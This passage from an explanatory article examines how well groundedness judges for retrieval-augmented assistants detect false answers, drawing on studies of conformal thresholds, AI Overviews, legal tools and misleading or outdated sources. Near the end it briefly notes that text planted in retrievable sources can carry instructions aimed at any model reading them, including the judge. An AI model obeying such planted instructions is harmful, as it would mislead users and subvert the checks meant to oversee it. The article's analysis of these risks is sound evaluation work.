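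This guarantee applies to the average error rate over similar traffic, not to a particular answer or kind of question. If 90% of the ungrounded answers are about returns and 10% about sizes, the judge could catch 98% of the first group and 68% of the second and still average 95%. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that the judge flags by mistake.

That omission can make it useless, as Sinha (2025) found in *The Semantic Illusion* when setting thresholds to catch 95% of ungrounded answers. The thresholds were set on scores from small models that measure how similar an answer is to its context or predict whether the context entails it.

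| Test set | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio (GPT-3) | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval (ChatGPT) | 94.5% | 100% |

The catch rate was close to the target everywhere, but on HaluEval the system reached it by flagging every grounded answer too. With the RAGTruth error rates, the shop's judge would flag about 8,830 of 10,000 answers, and 8.6% of those would be ungrounded, barely above the 8% among all answers. The similarity scores were the cause. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge on HaluEval, flagged 7% of the grounded answers while catching 67% of the ungrounded ones. Sinha estimates that the similarity scores would flag about 78% of the grounded answers at the same catch rate.

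*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that deletes low-scoring claims. This filter guarantees that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true according to a reference text. An answer with no claims left counts as a success. When the chosen share was high, the filter often met its guarantee by leaving the user little or nothing to read.

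The guarantee no longer holds when the new answers don't resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4, then filtered answers written by a small Qwen model. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, and it dropped most on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

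The shop could cause the same problem by switching to a new answering model, changing how it splits answers into claims, or starting to sell ski boots. The 5% guarantee would no longer hold if the kinds of mistakes in ungrounded answers changed. A change in only the number of ungrounded answers would not affect it, because the shop set its threshold using only ungrounded answers.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which extends conformal methods to systems that use software tools, shows that under such changes the guarantee becomes approximate and that keeping risk down may require many refusals or human reviews. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring recent traffic for drift and recalculating the thresholds when the drift passes a set limit. Recalculating takes little computation, but the shop would still need people to label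 new answers.

### When the judge changes

A small pilot from November 2026 shows how much can depend on the judge. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions and gave them reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A good response answers the covered parts and admits that it can't answer the rest.

Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and also scored them with Ragas, counting any score below 1 as a flag. Ragas flagged all 20, so it matched the hand labels only on the 15 that contained an unsupported claim. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%, so the corrected-rate formula would divide by zero. No other threshold separated the good responses from the bad ones. Ragas had marked advice, sums worked out from the supplied figures and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

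Mohammadi also compared the two models using a judge with a purpose-written prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, rated 54% of the parts as handled correctly in its own responses and 44% in Llama 3.1 8B's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses and gave Haiku 30% and Llama 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards both models.

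The pilot has only 30 test cases. One person wrote them and the judging rules, and did all the labelling. Both judges are from the same company, and the original 10-point lead was barely distinguishable from chance. In one round, Mohammadi and the judge disagreed on 12 of 30 parts, and Mohammadi later attributed five of those disagreements to mistakes in the hand labels. The correction formulas assume the hand labels are correct, so they would count such mistakes as the judge's errors. Mohammadi recommends repeating the hand check whenever the judge or its instructions change, and reporting results from more than one judge.

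*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion, although it concerns correctness and gives the judges a reference answer. It compared ten judge models on 600 answers to difficult questions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, which is probably an overestimate because the judges' own votes decided most of the labels. The judges differed much more in leniency than in accuracy. Leniency is the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer, and switching models changed it by up to 56 percentage points.

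A difference of that size would matter to the shop. Its judge makes 1,080 mistakes in 10,000 answers, and in 160 of them it misses an ungrounded answer. Another judge could make 1,080 mistakes but miss 700 ungrounded answers. It would be just as accurate, but it would flag 480 answers instead of 1,560 and catch only 100 of the 800 ungrounded ones.

Some conclusions hold when the judge changes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares methods that use a model's own uncertainty to predict its errors. Replacing the judge that decided which answers were wrong barely changed the ranking of the methods, yet for one model's long answers, the two judges agreed on only 72% of responses. That level of agreement may be enough for choosing between methods. But a shop that blocks answers acts on each verdict separately, and for more than a quarter of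 those responses, the choice of judge would have determined whether the customer saw them.

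## How often grounded answers are false

Even a perfect groundedness judge would pass some false answers. Fadeeva and colleagues split the chance that a claim is true into two parts, and the same identity holds for whole answers:

P(true) = P(grounded) × P(true given grounded) + P(ungrounded) × P(true given ungrounded)

Suppose that 90% of the shoe shop's answers are grounded, that 95% of the grounded answers are true, and that 60% of the rest are true. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 answers:

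| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Ungrounded | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Overall, 8.5% of the answers are false, and more than half of those (4.5% of all answers) are grounded. A perfect groundedness judge would block every answer in the bottom row, stopping 40 false answers but also 60 true ones. The share of false answers among those customers still saw would fall from 8.5% to 5%. To get below 5%, the shop would have to fix its documents or the way the assistant uses them.

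Many studies don't report the share of answers that are grounded but false. To measure it, researchers have to judge both support and truth for the same answers and report how the two verdicts combine. If they report only the total share of grounded answers, G, and the total share of correct answers, C, readers can only work out a range. The share that is grounded but false is at least G − C (or zero, if that is negative) and at most 1 − C (or G, if that is smaller). For the shop, G is 90% and C is 91.5%, so based on the totals alone, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 8.5%.

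### Google's AI Overviews

The most widely reported figures concern AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. For each search, Oumi's software took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages the overview cited. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's own groundedness judge, checked each sentence against the cited passages.

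In February, about 91% of the overviews were right, 39% with full support and about 52% without it. Oumi does not report how many of the 9% that were wrong had full support, so anywhere from 0% to 9% of all overviews could be fully supported but wrong. At the upper limit, 19% of fully supported overviews (9 of every 48) would be wrong.

The Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives examples of wrong answers with and without support. One overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. A Wikipedia page that the overview cited gave both years, so the false date had some support. Another overview claimed there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member, so a good groundedness judge would fail that answer.

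Oumi's correctness test covered only the fact the question asked for, while its support test covered every claim in the overview. An overview that took the right year from a cited page and then added an unsupported remark counted as correct but not fully supported. The 52% can therefore include overviews that had a source for their main point. The cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. The 39% may also contain falsehoods, since an overview could answer the question correctly and repeat a false detail from its source.

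The study may also make the overviews look less grounded than they were. Oumi analysed only searches in which every citation pointed to a specific passage, and it did not know what else Google's model had read. A claim could have had support further down the same page. People at Oumi checked some of HallOumi++'s verdicts by hand. In the one sample Oumi describes, which has 25 overviews, the judge made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. All 25 overviews were accurate, so the sample gives little idea of how the judge handles wrong answers.

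A Google spokesperson rejected the study, telling Ortiz (2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*) that it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors and did not reflect what people search for. The last objection has some merit. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, so the error rate is probably higher than on everyday searches. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the objection "somewhat valid" but told Ortiz that outside evaluations were crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest.

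In response to concerns about errors in the benchmark, Oumi says that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 points of their scores on a smaller version that Google has fact-checked. Three points is a small share of the 91% counted as correct, but a third of the 9% counted as wrong. Mistakes in the benchmark therefore affect the estimate of grounded but false answers proportionally more than the overall accuracy.

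The two rounds also show that accuracy can rise while support falls. Between October and February, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the model behind the overviews. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 39%. Comparing the models only on this last measure would have favored Gemini 2, even though it made more mistakes.

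### Legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as correct if it was factually right and relevant, even if it was only partial, and as incorrect if it contained any false information. They then labelled the correct answers for groundedness:

- A grounded answer cites valid and relevant legal documents for its key statements.
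- A misgrounded answer cites documents that don't support those statements or don't apply to the case.
- An ungrounded answer gives no citation for them.

The researchers counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They found that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so on just over one in six. Lexis+ AI was correct and grounded on 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 42% and Ask Practical Law AI on about 20%. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or left out citations on 62%. Westlaw's tool had more chances to include something false because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

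These figures can't show how often a grounded answer was false, because the team didn't label incorrect answers for groundedness. Answers that faithfully repeated an overruled case and answers that invented a rule would both count as incorrect. The questions were deliberately hard, and the companies have since changed their products.

A newer test does separate these errors. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) has 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal handbook. The paper combined two answering models with three embedding models, which select the passages that match a question. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer agreed with the reference and whether it was supported by the retrieved passages, even if they were the wrong passages. The paper charts grounded but incorrect answers as two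 kinds of error, depending on whether the system retrieved the right passage. The limits in the last column of this table follow from the paper's totals for support and correctness.

| Embedding model | Answering model | Grounded | Correct | Grounded but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 95% | 0–5% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 93% | 4–7% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 77% | 19–23% |
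| Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 76% | 11–24% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 75% | 17–25% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 73% | 9–27% |

The first and third rows have almost the same groundedness, at 95% and 96%. But about 20% of the answers in the third row were grounded and wrong, compared with at most 5% in the first. The difference comes from retrieval, because Kanon 2 found the right passage for 86% of the questions and Text Embedding 3 Large found it for 52%.

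Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2. They wrote the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages that answer them, which makes retrieval harder than for many real questions. They found their judge 99% accurate in an internal review.

Other legal tests don't show how often a well-sourced answer is wrong, because they average support and correctness separately or measure only one of them. The groundedness score in *CanLegalRAGBench* measures support by the evidence but not legal correctness. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which compares three legal tools, ChatGPT and human lawyers on 200 US questions, scores accuracy and the authority of the sources separately. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal tools were level with ChatGPT on accuracy but ahead on authority. Alexi, which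 makes one of the tools, announced through Business Wire that its tool was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers. At least one major vendor took part but withheld its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

### Agent memory

An AI agent that works with someone over months can store notes from their conversations and retrieve them later as context. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) presents one such system, QEMem, and compares it with others on questions about long recorded conversations. For 240 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 checked every factual claim in the answers of four systems. The paper reports how many answers were fully grounded and how many were both fully grounded and correct, and the difference gives the share that was grounded but not correct. The last column divides that share by the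 share of all answers that were not correct, which gives the fraction of wrong answers that a perfect groundedness judge would pass.

| System | Fully grounded | Correct and fully grounded | Grounded but not correct | Share of wrong answers that were grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMem | 77.7% | 73.2% | 4.5% | 50% |
| SimpleMem | 82.3% | 73.6% | 8.7% | 48% |
| MemR³ | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5% | 38% |
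| NEMORI | 62.2% | 55.4% | 6.8% | 32% |

QEMem's 4.5% happens to match the invented figure for the shop, and about half of its wrong answers were grounded, as in that example. SimpleMem had the highest groundedness and the most answers that were grounded but not correct.

An answer can be "not correct" without being false. If someone has mentioned four hobbies and the answer lists three, every claim in it may be true, but it still counts as wrong because it is incomplete. The paper doesn't separate such answers from false ones. The numbers are also small, since 4.5% of 240 is about 11 answers. The researchers inspected 29 disputed verdicts by hand and found that the judge had got nine wrong.

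Li and colleagues' judge also read passages from the original conversations, while an online judge would normally read only what the agent had retrieved. If a stored note misreported what someone said, an answer based on it would fail their test but pass the online check, so the share of grounded but wrong answers could be higher in actual use.

### Retail records

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, report all four combinations of support and correctness. They simulated sellers and buyers to create a retailer's records, including orders, reviews and customer inquiries, and wrote 1,680 questions about them. Many questions require several steps. One asks for the total revenue from a seller's highest-rated products, so the system has to find those products in the reviews and then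 add up their orders. Three language-processing experts reviewed every question, and the benchmark kept only those that all three approved.

Ten models gave 16,800 answers to the questions. The researchers found that 37% of the supported answers were wrong, and the two rounded figures in the table follow from that percentage.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | about 42% | 24.7% |
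| Unsupported | 0.9% | about 32% |

A perfect judge would block more than half of the wrong answers in this benchmark, and the correct answers it blocked would make up less than 1% of all answers. But more than a third of the answers it passed would still be wrong. False documents can't explain those errors, because the benchmark treats its records as the standard of truth, so the errors must come from how the systems found or used the records.

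The 37% figure pools strong and weak models on hard questions, so it doesn't predict the rate for a shop that mostly answers questions about returns. Some commercial products do far better. In the test that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* describes, about 2% of each RAG system's answers were wrong even though the system had returned sources. Excluding planted questions about gaps in the documents, Gemini gave 70 wrong answers out of 3,000 and CustomGPT.ai gave 64. The researchers didn't check whether the sources supported the wrong answers, so the share that was both grounded and wrong may be lower than 2%.

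### How often ungrounded answers are true

In the shop example, 60% of the ungrounded answers were true, but measured values vary widely. In the retail test, only about 3% of the unsupported answers were correct. The figure was about 80% for QEMem and at least 85% for AI Overviews, because 52% of overviews were correct without full support and at most another 9% were wrong without it.

Fadeeva and colleagues' data also give a high figure, this time for single claims. They had Llama 3B, a small model, answer general-knowledge and how-to questions from Wikipedia passages. The passages supported only 37.3% of its claims, but 91.0% of its claims were true. Even if every claim not labelled true was unsupported, at least about 86% of the unsupported claims were true. The researchers had asked the model to take half of its claims from its own knowledge, which partly explains why so many lacked support.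 They don't report how many supported claims were false, but only 5.8% of all claims were false, so false claims that were supported can't make up more than that share of the total.

Much of the variation probably depends on whether the model could know the answer without the context. A model can learn from its training how solar panels work, but it can't learn the revenue of a simulated seller, so it has to guess if the context doesn't support an answer. The way a study counts support also matters. The studies of AI Overviews and QEMem count a correct answer as ungrounded if it includes one unsupported aside.

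The shoe shop's assistant gets both kinds of question. When it states the shop's postage charges without support from the context, it is probably guessing, and blocking the answer does little harm. An unsupported remark that suede shoes stain easily in the rain is probably right, and blocking it would mostly deprive customers of useful advice. The shop could reasonably set a stricter threshold for claims about its own rules than for general advice.

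### Whether a true but unsupported claim is a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what to call these claims, and the choice can change a system's reported hallucination rate several times over. The rate for AI Overviews in February was about 9% if only wrong answers count as hallucinations, and between 52% and 61% if every answer without full support counts. In the retail test, more answers were wrong (about 57%) than unsupported (about 33%).

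Butler and Butler count an unsupported answer as a hallucination even when it is correct. They argue that lawyers need to verify a conclusion at least as much as they need it to be true. They write that a false conclusion with a source can be exposed, but "true but unverifiable conclusions can never be proven to be true". Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, made a similar point about AI Overviews when he asked of a true answer, "How can you check?" *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also says that users of knowledge-intensive applications often care more about whether they can verify an answer than about its correctness alone.

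Fadeeva and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for false statements. They argue that finding false claims matters more for fact-checking than finding unsupported ones. They criticise several datasets, including the dialogue dataset FaithDial, for labelling correct statements as hallucinations because the supplied text doesn't contain them. A judge trained on such labels learns to reject true statements that are missing from the supplied text.

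Butler and Butler's argument goes too far if "unverifiable" means only that the retrieved passages don't support the answer. A lawyer can look for the same rule in another book, and a customer can ask the shop about postage. But that takes effort, and the answer doesn't show them where to look. Many people may not check at all. The Decoder suggests that 90% accuracy is probably enough for most users to skip the linked pages on most searches. A source offers those users little protection if they never open it, and whether the answer is true matters more.

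Magesh and colleagues take a middle position, based on what an answer implies about its source. They classify a correct answer without a citation as incomplete, because it says nothing false but leaves out something the lawyer needs. If a correct answer cites a case that doesn't support it, they call it a hallucination, because the claim about the source is false. By the same reasoning, "return postage is free" would be incomplete if the shop's assistant gave no source, and a hallucination if it linked to the returns page, which doesn't mention postage.

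## Grounded answers from false, outdated or conflicting sources

The shoe shop's returns page is out of date, so its assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return shoes. A more accurate groundedness judge would not catch this mistake, because the judge receives the retrieved page and the answer, and both would be the same whether the shop allowed 30 days or 14. It would therefore return the same verdict in either case. A pass would let a false answer through if the limit were 14 days, and a fail would block a true one if it were 30.

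*FactCG* (2025), a paper on training such judges, defines the judge as a function M(doc, c) that maps a document and a claim to a score between 0 and 1. The shop's actual rule is not an input. A larger model or better training data would change the function but not its inputs. A judge whose verdicts are partly random would still be equally likely to pass the answer in both worlds. Karpowicz gives the example of a document stating that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. An answer that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest is grounded, although water boils there at about 70°C.

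The argument applies only when the two contexts are identical. If, in the second world, the returns page had a date from five years ago or the system had also retrieved a notice about the 14-day rule, the contexts would differ and a judge could react to the difference. But when an error doesn't change the context, no judge that relies on the context alone can detect it.

### Judges that use their own knowledge

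The argument leaves out the knowledge a large language model has from its training. A model used as a judge has probably learned that water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains, so it could reject the Everest answer. It can't do the same for the answer about the shop, because last month's decision about returns isn't in its training data.

A judge that uses its own knowledge no longer measures groundedness. It may fail a supported claim that conflicts with what it learned, or pass an unsupported claim that agrees with it. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, prompts the judge to check each claim against the context and general knowledge, yet defines the resulting score as the share of claims that the context supports. If a claim fails under that prompt, the developer can't tell whether to correct the answer or the document.

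Judges can also rely on their own knowledge when instructed not to. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers first against a correct reference answer and then against a false one. For example, they changed the reference answer for what Iceland is made up of from "volcanoes" to "glaciers". A judge that follows its instructions should then accept "glaciers" and reject "volcanoes". The table shows the results for science questions with plausible false references.

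| Judge | Accepted false answers that matched the reference | Accepted true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 97.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o mostly made the first kind of mistake, rejecting answers that matched the reference. Qwen2.5-72B mostly made the second kind.

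Less plausible references led to more grading errors. Another version of the test used false references taken from different questions, so the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell. GPT-4o then accepted only 14% to 43% of matching answers, depending on the dataset. It marked the matching answer about Mowgli wrong, writing in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect and the enemy should be Shere Khan. GPT-5 accepted at least 98.5% of matching answers in every version of the test.

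The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause, not the grading procedure. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the judge graded about as accurately as it did with the original reference. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly, probably because models have less firm knowledge of them. So a judge's knowledge is least likely to interfere or help where sources are most likely to go out of date.

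Stricter instructions helped only partly. On science questions with references taken from other questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 48.7 percentage points lower than with the true references. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason before answering widened the gap to 66.2 points. With plausible references, reasoning reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 17.8.

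This study used short reference answers, so its error rates may not apply to judges that read whole passages. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports the same kind of mistake with longer answers. In one case, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The context recommended sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil, and the model's answer repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check for agreement with the reference. That verdict would protect a user, but it doesn't show whether the model followed its context.

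Across 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may make the problem worse, but they base this on how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not on how it judged answers. GPT-5's results as a judge in the other study suggest that the problem is shrinking, at least for short references.

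### An experiment with corrupted passages

Fadeeva and colleagues measured how well a grounding score predicts truth when some sources are false. Llama 3B answered short factual questions from four datasets, with five Wikipedia passages for each question. AlignScore, a small encoder, scored how well the passages supported each answer. The researchers also compared the answers with the known correct ones.

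They then tested whether the score could pick out false answers. Suppose a system withholds its lowest-scoring answers first. If low scores tend to go with false answers, the remaining answers become more accurate as the system withholds more. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares this improvement with the best possible one:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the share withheld rises from zero to half. The system withholds answers in the order set by the score being tested for A_score, in random order for A_random, and with all false answers before any true ones for A_perfect. A PRR of 1 is therefore perfect, 0 equals chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

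The team repeated the test with two kinds of damaged context. In one, they replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones. In the other, GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date, person or place. The table also gives the PRR for the model's own confidence, meaning the probability that Llama assigned to the same answer without being given the passages.

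| Passages | Grounding score | Confidence without the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.207 | 0.247 |
| Half replaced with unrelated ones | 0.234 | 0.220 |
| Half rewritten with errors | −0.028 | 0.412 |

Unrelated passages made the model's answers less accurate but left the grounding score about as useful as before. Because an unrelated passage rarely supports a false answer, a low score still suggested that the answer was false. With rewritten passages, the score became useless for telling true answers from false ones, because the passage supports the false answer that the model takes from it.

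At the same time, the model's confidence without the passages became more useful. Once a passage was removed, Llama likely assigned a low probability to a false date it had just copied from it. This signal comes from outside the context, so the two-worlds argument doesn't apply to it. The team's detector, FRANQ, combines this signal with the grounding score.

Few real document collections have errors in half of their passages, so the drop would usually be smaller. The answering model and the judge were both small. A larger judge might have recognised some of the altered facts, but only by using its own knowledge. Even with the original passages, the grounding score was a weak guide to truth, with a PRR of only 0.207.

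### How often models follow a false source

A false source leads to a false answer only if the model follows it. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of questions whose contexts supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the context might be misleading and told them to give the factually correct answer. They still gave the context's wrong answer 57.9% of the time and the correct one 25.8% of the time. The remaining responses were refusals or other answers.

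Often the model could answer correctly without the misleading context. On one of the three sets, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly with no context and 42.0% with the misleading context. When the prompt instead instructed the models to answer strictly from the context, they gave the context's answer about 81% of the time on average. Many RAG systems treat retrieved text as authoritative, so they are closer to this strict setup.

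A perfect groundedness judge would make things worse here. It would pass the 57.9% of answers that followed the misleading context, and it would fail correct answers when the context supported only the wrong one.

RAG works because models rely on the text they are given, which also leads them to follow false text. On questions about accurate Wikipedia paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.2% without the paragraph to 94.2% with it. The shop wants its assistant to follow the returns page over what it learned about other shops in training.

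Larger commercial models can be misled too. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with a passage attached and told it to use only its own knowledge. It gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The expected answer was the one the model had given consistently beforehand, which wasn't always the only defensible one, so these figures measure how easily a passage changes the model's answer rather than how often it is right. An outdated rule usually reads like a current one, so it belongs with the plausible contradictions.

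Developers can make a model stick more closely to its context, but this has a drawback. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) looked at two kinds of error that occurred when the context conflicted with a model's knowledge. The model either ignored the context and answered from memory, or followed the context but took a wrong answer from misleading text. The figures below are from questions based on the SQuAD dataset.

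| Method | Ignored the context | Misled by the context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| Prompt that stresses the context | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| Changes to how the model picks each word | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

Both methods nearly halved the first kind of error. But the second kind about doubled with the prompt and more than doubled with the other method, so the total hardly changed. A groundedness judge should catch an answer that ignores the context but may well pass one that repeats something misleading from it. A developer who looked only at groundedness scores could conclude that either method had made the system much better.

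### An overruled legal standard

Text can also become false after someone writes it. In a trial run before their main study, Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard as the test for abortion restrictions. The US Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 but overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The correct answer was rational basis review, a test that laws pass much more easily.

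The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on its description of *Casey* rather than citing *Casey* itself. The list of citations showed *Reynolds* with a positive symbol from LexisNexis's service for checking whether a case is still good law. A filter that removed every overruled case would have removed *Casey* but kept *Reynolds*. A tool can take an outdated rule from any later opinion that describes it.

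A groundedness judge that read the passage from *Reynolds* could reasonably pass the answer. Retrieval doesn't solve the problem either, because most systems choose documents by how similar their text is to the question, and an outdated opinion can match as well as a current one. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A quick search will show that a case doesn't exist, but to find this error a lawyer has to open *Reynolds*, read it and know what has happened to *Casey* since.

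*Dobbs* is so well known that a large judge trained after 2022 might fail the answer based on its training data. That data is less likely to cover an obscure ruling and can't include one from last week. It can also be more outdated than the source. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that a judge without knowledge of the latest guidelines may favor the outdated answer. In the summer of 2022, a judge trained a year earlier could have failed the correct answer even with the *Dobbs* opinion in its context.

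### Sources that disagree

Suppose the shop adds the 14-day rule to its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) but forgets to update the returns page, and the system retrieves both. The context now contains the correct rule, but the judge still can't identify which rule is correct. If it scores each passage separately and keeps the highest score, it might give "30 days" 0.97 because of the returns page and "14 days" 0.96 because of the FAQ, so both answers would pass. Likewise, both of the opening years that the Wikipedia page gave for the Bob Marley Museum would pass.

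Joining the passages into one text doesn't help. In strict logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so both answers would follow from the context, as would any other. A language model judge won't accept every statement, but it still needs a rule for claims that one passage supports and another contradicts. Both answers pass if any support is enough, and both fail, including the correct one, if any contradiction is enough to reject a claim.

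A single score for the whole context also hides the disagreement between sources. With a score of 0.97, "30 days" looks as safe as if every source agreed. Checking the claim against each passage separately would show that one supports it and another contradicts it, but this would take more comparisons, and somebody would still have to find out which source is current.

The assistant could also tell the customer that the shop's pages disagree. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do this, using pairs of passages that supported different answers. The models had to recognise both answers as possible. When both passages were plausible, the six models had F1 scores between 41 and 61, with GPT-5.2 at 59.7. All six did better when one passage was implausible. A groundedness check wouldn't reveal these failures, since an answer that mentions only one side is still supported by a passage.

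Repetition can make a model more likely to follow the wrong source. When Sun and colleagues repeated a passage several times in the context, the models made fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often. Old rules tend to appear in more places than new ones. The shop's 30-day rule might still be in three help articles and an old newsletter, while the 14-day rule is only in the FAQ.

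Someone could also deliberately plant false text in any source that outsiders can edit and the system retrieves. The judge's inputs are the same whether the text is a lie or an honest mistake, so it would pass an answer that repeats the text. Planted text can also contain instructions aimed at any model that reads it, including the judge, which reads the same passages as the assistant. Sun and colleagues warn that forcing a judge to rely more on its context, to stop it from falling back on its own knowledge, could make it more vulnerable to such instructions.

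## Wrong answers from true sources

Suppose the shoe shop has corrected its returns page to 14 days, and everything else on its website is true. Its assistant can still mislead customers with answers that a groundedness judge would pass. A stricter judge would catch some of these errors, but it would miss others because every claim in the answer is supported.

### A dropped qualifier

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the source sentence is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Azure corrects an answer of 5% to "The interest rate is 4.5%", which omits the date.

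A strict judge should fail Azure's corrected answer. Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, annotators read a statement as of a stated time, and missing context is enough to fail it. Because the user asked for the current rate, the answer means that the rate is 4.5% today, which a figure from July 2024 can't establish. The judge should also fail the original 5%, but only because the source doesn't give today's rate. The answer "The rate was 4.5% in July 2024, and I have no later figure" would pass, and the user would know to look further.

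A judge that failed every present-tense claim because its source describes the past would block nearly everything, including answers based on returns pages, where sentences are rarely dated. A workable rule is that an answer must keep any date, condition or limit in its source if the claim would be broader without it. The interest rate sentence presumably includes a date because rates change. The same rule would fail "you have 14 days to return the shoes" when the page allows this only for unworn shoes.

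How much a missing date matters also depends on when the user asks. The undated answer would probably do no harm in August 2024, but it might by July 2026. The request in Microsoft's example contains the question, the answer and the source but not the current date, so the judge can't tell how old the figure is. A developer could add the current date to the context.

### The wrong product, person or country

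A true statement can become false when an answer applies it to something else. *MAM-AI*, the medical assistant for Zanzibar, stores a passage on when to withhold "the drug". The warning signs are fewer than 16 breaths a minute, missing knee reflexes, and less than 30 ml of urine an hour over the past four hours. Only the section heading shows that the drug is magnesium sulfate, given for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Without the heading, the assistant could give the same limits for a different drug, and a judge that read only the list would have no basis for rejecting the answer. The system therefore stores each passage with its section headings.

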